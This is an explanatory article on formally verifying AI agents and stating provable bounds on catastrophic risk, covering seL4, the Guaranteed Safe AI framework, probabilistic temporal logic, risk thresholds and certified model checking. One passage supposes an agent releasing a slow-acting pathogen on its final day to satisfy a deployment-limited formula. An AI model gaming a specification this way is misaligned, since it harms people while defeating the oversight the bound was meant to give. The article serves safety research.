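# Formal verification of AI agents and provable bounds on catastrophic risk

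## What does it mean to verify a system formally?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have formally verified operating-system kernels, compilers and encryption software. Doing the same for an AI agent acting in the world could establish a claim like "the chance that this agent kills all humans is below 0.1 percent". Whether this is possible depends on what such a proof consists of and what it leaves out.

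### Behaviours, allowed behaviours and a small proof

A program's state is everything it holds in memory at one moment. One run of the program is a sequence of states, which computer scientists call a trace or a behaviour. Most programs have a great many possible behaviours, because their inputs and the timing of their parallel parts vary. A specification is the set *A* of behaviours its author allows. If *B* is the set of all the program's possible behaviours, verifying the program means proving that every behaviour in *B* is also in *A*.

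Testing examines only some members of *B*, so it can reveal a bug but can never show that none remain, even if a million members turn out to be good. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026), an account of a career spent first on proofs and then on random testing, quotes Edsger Dijkstra's old remark to this effect.

Here is a program small enough to verify by hand. It makes payments for someone with a budget of 100 dollars.

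1. Set *spent* to 0.
2. Wait for a request to pay *r* dollars, where *r* is a whole number, zero or more.
3. If *spent* + *r* is at most 100, pay *r* and add *r* to *spent*. Otherwise refuse.
4. Go back to step 2.

The specification is that the total paid out never exceeds 100 dollars. No tester could try every sequence of requests, since there are infinitely many. The proof is by induction on the statement "*spent* equals the total paid out, and *spent* is at most 100". At the start both numbers are 0, so the statement holds. Suppose it holds when a request arrives. If the program refuses, neither number changes. If the program pays, both numbers rise by *r*, so they stay equal, and step 3 has already established that the new value is at most 100. Either way, the statement still holds for the next request, and so for every request after it. A statement that remains true after every step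 is called an invariant, and much of the labour in real verifications goes into finding invariants.

The proof covers every value of *r* without assigning probabilities to them, so it doesn't depend on who sends the requests or how often. Computer scientists call leaving a value open in this way nondeterminism.

The induction does assume ordinary arithmetic, though. Many computers store whole numbers in 32 bits, and a sum that passes about 4.3 billion wraps round to a small number. With *spent* at 50, a request for 4,294,967,295 dollars gives a sum of 49, which passes the test in step 3, and the program pays out over four billion dollars. The induction contains no mistake, but it applies only to a machine whose whole numbers have no size limit.

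### Safety and liveness

A program that refused every request would also meet the specification above. "The total never exceeds 100" is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. Any violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, and a finite record up to that moment is enough to prove it. "The program eventually answers every request" is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens sooner or later. No finite record can refute it, because the answer might still come. Adding a deadline of, say, five seconds turns the requirement into a safety property, because a violation then occurs at the moment the deadline passes without an answer.

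Every requirement on single runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property, and the two call for different arguments. Invariants do for safety. Liveness takes a proof of progress, for instance by finding a quantity that shrinks at each step and cannot shrink forever. (Secrecy fits neither box. Whether a program leaks a password depends on how its runs with different passwords compare, so no single run shows the leak.)

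"This agent never kills all humans" is a safety property, and an agent that nobody switches on satisfies it. A safety guarantee is therefore only interesting for an agent that also does something useful.

### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checking is the more automatic of the two main techniques. A model checker explores every reachable state of a finite model of the system and, if it finds a forbidden one, returns the sequence of steps that leads to it. This is easy for the payment program, because *spent* takes only 101 values. Ten such programs running side by side have 101^10 combined states, or about 10^20. This is the state explosion problem, and Donaldson doubts that better AI will change it fundamentally, since a clever language model does not shrink the state space.

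It helps to leave out detail carefully. An overapproximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so if nothing goes wrong in the model, nothing goes wrong in the real system. This can cause false alarms. For example, a model of the payment program that ignored the test in step 3 would allow payment at any time, and the checker would report an overspend that cannot happen in the real program.

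A verifier is *sound* if it never passes a system that violates its specification, and *complete* if it passes every system that meets it. Overapproximation gives up completeness to keep soundness. This is surely the right choice when the forbidden event is a catastrophe, since a false alarm only creates extra work, while a false pass could let the catastrophe happen. But a tool can be unsound even when the method it implements is sound on paper. When Donaldson's group ran generated designs through the commercial checkers that hardware firms rely on to approve chips, it found failures of both soundness and completeness, which have since been confirmed and fixed.

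Theorem proving takes more work than model checking but applies more widely. A person, or now an AI system, writes the argument in a formal logic, and a program called a proof assistant (Isabelle, Lean and Rocq are the best known) checks it. The induction above works for a budget of any size, so one short proof covers infinitely many programs that a model checker would have to check one at a time.

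We can trust a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read because a program can check it. Each line of the proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules, and the program checks the lines one by one. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, just as you can check a factorization by multiplying the factors without knowing how someone found them. So the checker can be short even when the proof runs to millions of lines, and we don't need to trust the person or program that found the proof.

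A formal proof still depends on trusting the checker, the hardware, the assumptions, and the definitions in the theorem's statement, which together make up the trusted base. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that no incorrect proof entered the record over 37 days and 2,087 commits of AI-written work directed by one person. The errors were in the statements and the design, which a proof checker cannot verify because it has nothing to compare them with.

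### A verified kernel

The classic success is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of the system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can bring down everything else. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does, then a more detailed version, then the C program. They proved that the C program does only what the detailed version allows, and that the detailed version does only what the abstract specification allows. Their model lets user programs do anything, so the result holds even if those programs are buggy or malicious. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and every call to it returns.

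The seL4 proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the seL4 proof itself and 9 into tools and libraries that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. In the harder of the two proofs, four fifths of the effort went into establishing invariants. Student projects and a port to other hardware had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

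Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache management were correct, and they left 1,200 lines of start-up code out of the proof. The seL4 Foundation's current list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, still includes the assembly code, hardware and start-up code, but no longer includes the compiler on some processors, because an automatic tool now checks its output. The proofs also assume that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets stay secret does not cover leaks through timing.

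The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the hardware assumptions, the compiler assumptions and the start-up code. The Foundation exists to promote seL4, so its count is not neutral. Still, if the proof is good, we would expect the remaining defects to be in the parts it does not cover.

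AI has since reduced the effort that verification takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days, with AI agents writing most of the 1.6 million lines of proof. They verified the compiled machine code, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind verified the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal in four weeks, with human experts reviewing every specification.

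People still have to check the definitions and models that a theorem rests on, which are much smaller than the proof but not trivial. The main theorem about xv6 rests on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and a processor model more than 21,000 lines long. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in that model, which is the official one. Late in the project, they also learned that their theorem about surviving a power cut was empty because it assumed that the machine started each time with a fresh disk, so there was never any damage to survive. The proof assistant had correctly accepted the theorem, because it was true.

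Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that the specification captures what people want. The xv6 theorem passed verification but failed validation. The payment program quite possibly does the same, since it would meet its specification even if it sent all 100 dollars to a swindler. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. They argue that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and simpler to reason about, so mistakes in it are easier to see. That is a fair defence for a kernel, but ways of checking a specification matter more as specifications come to involve people.

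### From a kernel to an agent

An AI agent is harder to verify than a kernel, partly because nobody wrote its central component. The designers of the seL4 kernel could say why each data structure was safe, and the proof has over 150 invariants that record their reasons. Training a neural network produces a very large array of numbers, with no such reasons attached. One can still verify the software around the network. Donaldson has begun a project to prove that the programs serving a language model compute exactly the function that the model's numbers define, which is an unusually clean specification. Success would rule out faults in the serving code but would not show whether the model's answers are harmful.

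The environment is a further difficulty. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes a process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal. An agent makes up its course of action as it goes, using tools and surroundings for which no designer supplied a complete model. To prove anything about outcomes, one has to assume something about how the world responds. The seL4 team could let users do anything because the kernel's specification concerns what the kernel itself does. A specification about human deaths concerns what happens afterwards, and if anything may follow from anything, every output leads to disaster in some possible behaviour of the world, so no agent could meet the specification.

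Formal verification also requires stating the aim mathematically. "Pay out at most 100 dollars" is fairly easy to translate, but "do no harm" requires definitions of harm and of causing it, and people disagree about the borderline cases.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a framework meant for exactly this situation. It has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the agent's outputs change its surroundings.
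- The *specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* supplies a guarantee, with a certificate that others can audit, that the agent meets the specification relative to the world model.

Without a world model, a verifier can only deal with relations between inputs and outputs, such as the cap on payments. A world model lets it deal with relations between inputs and *outcomes*, such as whether what the money buys harms anyone. In the earlier notation, *B* becomes the set of behaviours of the agent and the modelled world together, and *A* becomes the set of histories that people find acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for the most important requirements of any kind, which is broader than the technical sense above.

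The guarantee can be a proof that no modelled behaviour is unacceptable, or something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of unacceptable behaviour. A 0.1 percent claim would need the weaker form. In either case, Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover *all* potential future effects relevant to the specification, and overapproximate them where feasible. For a kernel, that meant modelling one processor and listing assumptions that fit on a web page. For an agent with internet access, it means modelling a good deal of human behaviour, which Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can do both accurately and intelligibly. They suggest using nondeterminism there too, by giving each person a set of possible behaviours and proving the guarantee for the whole set. The set must include what people will really do but still be narrow enough that some useful agent passes.

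## How would "under a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone" be stated formally?

The sentence "the chance that this agent kills all humans is below 0.1 percent" does not specify a time period, a set of users or a description of the world from which to calculate the chance. A verifier needs all three, and some choices make the claim a million times stronger than others.

### From the sentence to a formula

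Dalrymple and colleagues define most of the terms needed for a formal statement in their appendix. The agent is represented by a *policy*, written π, which is a function that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. This covers an agent that remembers and adapts during a run, because its memory is part of that history. Retraining produces a new policy, which needs a new proof.

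The world model, *m*, takes the current state of the world and the agent's action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The set has one member if the model specifies the probabilities exactly, and more than one (a credal set) if it leaves them partly unspecified. The model also includes the users, whose requests reach the agent as observations.

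"Kills all humans" becomes an event *K*, the set of histories in which the agent has killed every human. Deciding which histories belong in *K* is hard, but we assume for now that someone has done it and that each state records whether *K* has happened. The claim also needs a time horizon of *T* steps.

Now for the probability. Suppose we fix the starting state and some rule, σ, that settles every choice *m* leaves open, including what users ask for. Then the probability of any one history is a product: the chance of the agent's first action under π, times the chance of the state and observation that follow, times the chance of the second action, and so on. Adding up the histories in *K* gives the chance of catastrophe. If *M* is the set of world models that we take seriously, the whole claim is:

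*For every model m in M, every permitted starting state and every rule σ, the probability that K happens within T steps is less than 0.001.*

For example, suppose that at each step an agent runs a dangerous experiment with probability 0.1 and otherwise waits. The model doesn't specify how careful the laboratory is, so the probability that an experiment kills everyone can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Under the worst σ, this probability is always 0.5 percent, which makes the risk per step 0.05 percent. The claim holds for this agent over two steps, where the total risk is just under 0.1 percent, but fails over three, where it can reach about 0.15 percent.

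Requiring the bound to hold for "every rule σ" is much stricter than requiring it on average. An agent might be harmless with 9,995 users in 10,000 and certain to kill everyone if it meets one of the other five. For a user drawn at random, the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 percent, which is under the limit. But the claim above is false for this agent, because some σ sends in one of the five, and the chance is then 100 percent. The average is misleading in practice too, since after 10,000 random draws the chance that the agent has met at least one of the five is over 99 percent.

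Computer scientists have a compact notation for claims of this kind, called probabilistic computation tree logic, which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. It writes F for "at some point" and G for "at every point", so the claim for one model becomes:

`P<0.001 [ F≤T K ]`

The formula means "the probability that the agent kills everyone within the next *T* steps is less than 0.001". If the model leaves choices open, the formula is true only if this bound holds for every way σ of making those choices.

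One can also put one probability inside another:

`P≥1 [ G≤T ( K or P<0.001 [ F≤day K ] ) ]`

The nested formula means that, with probability 1, at every moment up to *T*, unless everyone is already dead, the chance that the agent kills everyone within the next day is below 0.001. Neither formula implies the other. The simple one allows the agent to gamble once, with a 0.09 percent chance of entering a state from which everyone is sure to die that day. The nested one rules out that gamble but allows a risk of just under 0.1 percent every day, which compounds to about 97 percent over ten years.

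Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as a combination of a policy π, a world model *m*, a specification ψ and a verifier *V*. Here ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, rather than just listing allowed behaviours. The verifier takes the same pair and returns a set of numbers meant to contain ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if that set is permissible. For the extinction claim, we can let ψ(π, *m*) be the largest chance of *K* within *T* steps under any σ. The permissible sets are then those that lie wholly below 0.001.

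The definition asks only that the verifier compute *or estimate* ψ. It doesn't require the true value to lie in the returned set, so anyone who wants a sound bound has to add that condition. It also allows a verifier that runs forever and keeps improving its answer. (As printed, the condition for this has each answer contained in the later ones, so the answers could only widen. Improvement needs the reverse.)

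### Per action, per year or in total

If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63.2 percent. To keep the total risk over a million actions to 0.1 percent, the risk per action has to be about one in a billion. An agent that acts once a second takes a million actions in under twelve days.

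The second calculation doesn't require the risks to be independent. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so one in a billion per action guarantees at most 0.1 percent over a million actions. The first calculation does assume independence, though. Suppose all the risk comes from one hidden flaw, which the agent has with probability 0.1 percent and which would make any of its actions fatal. Then the total risk over 1,000 actions is still 0.1 percent. Without knowing how the risks are related, we can conclude from "0.1 percent per action" only that the total over 1,000 actions is between 0.1 and 100 percent.

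Risk also accumulates over time. A constant, independent risk of 0.1 percent a year becomes 9.5 percent over a century. With no time limit, any constant risk per step, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually. A claim about all future time can be true only if the risk shrinks fast enough for the sum to stay small, for instance if it is 0.05 percent in the first year and halves each year after that.

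A bound stated for "this agent" applies to each agent separately. A developer who releases a new version every month and proves a 0.1 percent bound for each could be running a total risk of 11 percent after ten years without violating any of those bounds. Risk also accumulates across a hundred companies with one agent each. It seems safer to set a single risk budget for all agents and divide it among them, but then someone has to decide how much each developer gets.

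Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an agent for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The time limit makes the proof easier because there are fewer outputs to cover. But a deployment can cause deaths after it ends. An agent that released a slow-acting pathogen on its last day would satisfy a formula that counted only deaths during the deployment. The formal claim therefore needs to specify both how long the agent acts and a longer period over which deaths count.

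### Compared with what?

The event *K* counts only deaths that the agent causes, so it requires a theory of causation. If the event were extinction from any cause, the combined risk from wars, pandemics and asteroids might well exceed 0.1 percent over a long horizon, and then no agent could meet the bound, even one that is never switched on.

Another option is to compare two probabilities. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the 2026 plan of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aims to write specifications as claims in probabilistic temporal logic, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". If π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, the claim would be that the chance of extinction under π exceeds the chance under π₀ by less than 0.001. The simple formula above cannot express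 this because it describes only one system. A proof would need an upper bound on the chance under π and a lower bound on the chance under π₀, both in the same world model.

The same agent can satisfy one of these versions and fail another. For example, if the background risk of extinction is 1 percent over some period, and the agent would remove half of it but add 0.3 percentage points of its own, the total falls to 0.8 percent.

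- An absolute limit of 0.1 percent on extinction from any cause rejects the agent, and also rejects leaving it off.
- A limit of 0.1 percent on extinction that the agent causes rejects it, because of the 0.3 points.
- A limit of 0.1 percent on the increase over doing nothing accepts it, because there is no increase.

The relative limit gives the right answer if only humanity's survival matters, but arguably not if it also matters who imposes a risk on whom, because the agent's developer would be exposing billions of people to a new danger without asking them.

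A relative limit can also be far too lenient. Suppose a company expects a rival to deploy an agent with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone unless the company deploys its own first. Compared with doing nothing, deploying its own agent with a 5 percent chance adds no risk. Doing nothing is also sometimes dangerous in itself. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. Such a system should be compared with a backup controller or with a world in which nobody deployed it, and these two baselines can be very different.

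In another appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define harm relative to a *default* instead of inaction. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. An agent that could stop a plague but does nothing causes no harm relative to inaction, but it does cause harm under this definition if the plague leaves people worse off than normal. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and expect it to be hard to apply in a complex world model. Someone also has to choose the default, and much of the disagreement about what counts as harm becomes disagreement about that choice.

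### Chance, ignorance and confidence

The 0.001 in the formula is the probability of catastrophe if the world works as *m* describes. It doesn't include the chance that *m* is wrong, which can be accounted for in two ways.

The Bayesian approach is to give each model a probability and average the risk across models. Suppose we give 99 percent probability to a model in which the risk is 0.01 percent, and 1 percent to a model in which it is 10 percent. The average is about 0.11 percent, which is over the limit even though the risk in the more probable model is a tenth of that limit. Nearly all of the average comes from the model we think is probably wrong. If we cannot justify any probabilities over models, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, the claim has to hold for every model in the set, as in the formula with "every model *m* in *M*". We then use the highest risk in the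 set, which here is 10 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds of uncertainty, and they consider finding a satisfactory way to do this a key challenge.

A tester who runs an agent many times might report a risk "below 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence". The confidence level means that the tester used a method that gives a true upper limit at least 95 percent of the time. The actual risk could still be above 0.1 percent, and the result puts no limit on it in the cases where the method fails. If someone treated the remaining 5 percent as the probability that the limit is wrong, and knew nothing more, the overall chance of catastrophe could be as high as 5.1 percent, about fifty times the reported limit. So a claim about extinction that rests on testing has to state the confidence as well as the limit, and for a limit this low the confidence may matter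 more.

### Kinds of guarantee

Two verifiers can both output "0.1 percent" and mean quite different things by it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | What the verifier does | What "0.1 percent" would then be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | A guess |
| 1 to 3 | Runs tests, at first ad hoc, then standardised, then randomised from a template | An estimate |
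| 4 and 5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failure, from outside or by looking at internal states | An estimate after a harder search |
| 6 and 7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever, at level 7 starting where trouble is likeliest | A number that becomes correct in the limit |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has not yet covered | A number with a known gap |
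| 9 | Proves a sound bound, which includes proving that the probability is 0 | An upper limit that is true in the model |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The same limit, with a readable reason |

A yes-or-no proof, like the one for the payment program, is the special case of level 9 where the probability of failure is 0. This is stronger than the 0.1 percent claim, but it may sometimes be easier to prove, because if an overapproximation contains no path to catastrophe, there are no probabilities to calculate.

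A procedure that converges in the limit is certain to reach the right answer eventually, but it can still output 0.01 percent for a thousand years when the true probability is 50 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues count an asymptotic guarantee as guaranteed safe AI, but they write that *strong* guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. Levels 6 and 7 seem too weak for deciding whether to switch a system on.

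Even at level 8, covering all but 0.01 percent of the possible states does not prove that the risk is below 0.01 percent. The agent may spend most of its time in the states that the search missed, or an attacker may steer it there. Turning coverage into a bound requires a further argument about how likely the uncovered states are, and that argument has to come from the world model.

Level 10 matters less for trust than one might expect, because a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody could read. Taken literally, the 0.1 percent claim is therefore at level 9.

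### Where could the number come from?

The 0.1 percent limit is an input to the verifier, and no theorem yields it as the right limit. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths, roughly as many as die on the world's roads in seven years. This counts only people alive now, so anyone who also cares about future generations will think the loss much larger.

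Other industries have had to choose such numbers. Under European certification guidance for large aeroplanes, each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this limit on past accidents. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs were to do no worse, so the limit for all system failures together was one in ten million per flight hour. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit by a hundred. Nobody can repeat this calculation for extinction, because there is no accident record to start from.

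The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and such an accident may kill nobody. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive developed its limits for the nuclear industry and later applied them more widely. It treats a one in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most that a worker should have to tolerate, and one in 10,000 as the most for members of the public. The worker limit of 0.1 percent is a poor precedent for an AI agent, because an agent with that chance per year of killing everyone would expose every member of the public to ten times the public limit, even before we consider that they would all die together.

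Regulators can limit accidents that kill many people at once by setting what Dalrymple and colleagues call a societal risk curve, which gives the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. One point on the Health and Safety Executive's curve is that an accident that kills 50 people or more should happen less than once in 5,000 years. If the acceptable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, as British practice often assumes, the limit for 8.3 billion deaths is about one in 800 billion per year. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites falls with the square of the number of deaths, which gives a limit about 80 billion times lower. Nobody designed either curve for extinction, but both give limits far below 0.1 percent.

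For AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested in interviews that the acceptable risk of extinction might be around one in 100 million per year, which would still be 83 expected deaths a year. Most company policies don't put a number on the acceptable probability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and then sets thresholds for a model's capabilities. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung defended relying mainly on capability thresholds in 2024. They consider limits on risk more principled, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them directly, and recommend using the estimates to help set capability thresholds. A sound bound would remove the part of that objection that concerns calculation within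 a model.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee holds that the Government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the evidence behind this view. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants ministers to set the limits, the AI Security Institute to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits.

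This fits the guaranteed safe AI proposals rather well. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode risk criteria, ideally ones settled by collective deliberation, and Ammann asks how to make such choices legitimate to the people they affect, including when those people's attitudes to risk are only partly known. However, deliberation about what risk is acceptable won't settle how large the risk is. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. Ministers who chose a limit would also have to choose its unit, time horizon and baseline, since a company free to pick those could meet almost any limit.

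## How is a probability bound computed from a model of the world?

If the world model and the definition of catastrophe are right, whether an agent's risk is below 0.1 percent is a mathematical question with a definite answer. If the model is small enough to store in a computer, a program can calculate the risk. With a larger model, nobody can calculate the risk exactly, but there may still be a proof that it is below 0.1 percent.

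### A world with three states

The simplest kind of model is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities for which state comes next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, so the state has to record anything about the past that affects the future. Here is a Markov chain for a world with an agent in it:

- From *normal*, the next step leads to *incident* with probability 0.0001. Otherwise the world stays *normal*.
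- From *incident*, the next step leads to *catastrophe* with probability 0.01. Otherwise the world returns to *normal*.
- *Catastrophe* is permanent.

Let *n*(*k*) be the chance of catastrophe within *k* steps if the world is now *normal*, and *i*(*k*) the same chance if it is now in *incident*. With no steps left, both are 0. With more steps left, each is an average over what the next step could bring:

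`n(k) = 0.9999 × n(k−1) + 0.0001 × i(k−1)`

`i(k) = 0.01 + 0.99 × n(k−1)`

After one round of calculation, *n* is 0 and *i* is 0.01. After two rounds, *n* is 0.000001. After 1,000 rounds, *n* is 0.000998, so the claim `P<0.001 [ F≤1000 K ]` is true in this model. After 10,000 rounds, *n* is 0.00995, so the same claim for 10,000 steps is false. This procedure, called value iteration, works the same way for a model with a million states.

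A probabilistic model checker automates this computation. The user writes a description of the model and a formula, and the program builds the states, sets up the equations and solves them. The best-known tools are PRISM and Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of applications, including airbags, pacemakers and satellites. Safety questions tend to be simple to write down, but answering them can take a lot of computation when the probabilities are very low.

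A bound for the three-state world can also be computed without iteration. For a catastrophe to happen at a given step, the world must have been *normal* two steps earlier, then had an incident, and then gone from the incident to a catastrophe. The chance of this is at most 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. No catastrophe can happen at the first step, so it can happen at only 999 of the 1,000 steps. Adding the chances for those steps, as with the risk per action earlier, gives a total of at most 0.0999 percent. This is called the union bound.

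The shortcut is sound because it can only overestimate the probability. It treats the world as certain to be *normal* two steps earlier, and it counts overlapping possibilities more than once. It also needs less information than value iteration. The chance of an incident could vary from step to step in a way nobody understands, and the bound would still hold as long as that chance never exceeded 0.0001 and the chance of escalation never exceeded 0.01. However, over two million steps the shortcut gives a bound of 200 percent, which is true but useless because no probability can exceed 100 percent.

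### When the agent has choices

A Markov decision process adds actions to a Markov chain. In each state the agent picks one of the available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state.

Suppose that the agent has two options in *incident*. It can *repair*, which has the probabilities given above, or it can *patch*, which leads to catastrophe with probability 0.005 and otherwise leaves the incident unresolved. To find the highest risk that any policy can produce, value iteration takes the larger of the two values at each round:

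`i(k) = max( 0.01 + 0.99 × n(k−1), 0.005 + 0.995 × i(k−1) )`

Over 1,000 steps, the highest risk is now 7.7 percent. The policy that produces it patches on every step except the last, when it repairs. A safety check that covered only one step would wrongly rate patching as the safer choice, because patching is half as dangerous as repairing on any single step. But patching lets the incident continue, so the risk builds up. Model checkers can return the worst policy along with the probability, which helps a designer see what went wrong.

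Fixing the agent's policy π turns the decision process back into a Markov chain. If π is unknown, or is a neural network too large to analyse, we can instead compute the maximum probability of catastrophe over *all* policies, including those that use the full history and those designed to cause a catastrophe. If this maximum is below the limit, so is the risk from any agent acting in the same decision process. The same calculation covers other choices that the model leaves open, such as what users ask for.

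The drawback is that a single dangerous option can push the bound above the limit. In this example, an agent that always repairs would meet the 0.1 percent limit, but the maximum over all policies is 77 times that limit. If the designer removes the option to patch, the bound meets the limit again, whatever the agent's motives.

The maximum also assumes that the policy can see the complete state of the world, which no real agent can. This assumption can overstate the risk but not understate it, and the difference is often small. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. In one variant, someone secretly takes some of the fruit before the game starts. Players who can see what is left win with probability at most 0.666, and players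 who cannot see it win with probability 0.660.

### Knowing when to stop

With a time limit of *T* steps, value iteration finishes after *T* rounds. Without one, it keeps approaching the answer forever, so the program needs a stopping rule. A natural one is to stop once every value changes by less than one in a million in a round. In the original three-state world, catastrophe is certain in the long run, so the right answer is 100 percent, but a program with this rule would stop after three rounds and report 0.0002 percent.

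Interval iteration avoids this mistake. It first removes any loops in which a policy could stay forever, then runs the calculation twice, once upwards from 0 and once downwards from 1. The true probability always lies between the two results, and the program stops when they are close enough. For the three-state world, this takes about 14 million rounds.

However, the program can still contain errors. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding and faults in other people's software libraries. Their remedy is to make Storm output a certificate, so that nobody needs to trust Storm. To certify an upper bound, Storm returns a number *x*(*s*) for each state *s*. A separate program then checks two things:

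- *x*(*s*) is 1 for every catastrophic state.
- For every other state and every action available there, *x*(*s*) is at least the average of *x* over the possible next states.

If both are true, no policy can raise the chance of catastrophe from any state *s* above *x*(*s*). Chatterjee's group proved this in Isabelle and generated the checking program from the proof. This meets the standard for a sound bound, level 9 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding errors. The checks also exposed bugs in Storm during the method's development.

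Chatterjee and colleagues solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems with the better of two algorithms, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each problem. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and models with more than 10 million usually ran out of time. Nobody has yet verified the software that turns a written description of a model into its list of states and probabilities.

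### Certificates for models too large to list

A list of values is no use for a model with infinitely many states, but a formula can take its place. A *supermartingale certificate* is a function *V* that gives every state a number and has three properties:

1. *V*(*s*) is at least 0 for every state *s*.
2. *V*(*s*) is at least 1 for every bad state.
3. From every state that is not bad, the expected value of *V* after one step is at most its current value. If the agent has choices, this must hold for each of them.

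If such a function exists, the chance of ever reaching a bad state from a starting state *s*₀ is at most *V*(*s*₀). (A supermartingale is a quantity that is never expected to rise, like a gambler's money in a casino.)

To prove this bound, suppose the process stops as soon as it reaches a bad state, so that *V* keeps the value it has there. By the third property, the expected value of *V* never rises, so after *T* steps it is at most *V*(*s*₀). Let *p* be the chance that the process reaches a bad state within *T* steps. In those runs *V* is at least 1, and in all the others it is at least 0, so its expected value is at least *p*. Therefore *p* is at most *V*(*s*₀). This is true for every *T*, so the chance of *ever* reaching a bad state is also at most *V*(*s*₀).

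For a small instance, take the random walk that Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, use as their running example, and think of it as a reserve of some vital supply. At each step the reserve grows by one unit with probability 0.51 and shrinks by one with probability 0.49. Catastrophe is an empty reserve. There is no upper limit to the reserve, so no program could list all the states. Let *V*(*x*) = (49/51)^*x*, where *x* is the size of the reserve. This is never negative, and it is 1 when the reserve is empty. Its expected value after one step is

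`0.51 × (49/51)^(x+1) + 0.49 × (49/51)^(x−1)`

The first term equals 0.49 × *V*(*x*) and the second equals 0.51 × *V*(*x*), so they add up to *V*(*x*) and the third property holds. The upper bound on the chance of ever running out is therefore about 67 percent with a reserve of 10 units and just under 0.1 percent with 173 units.

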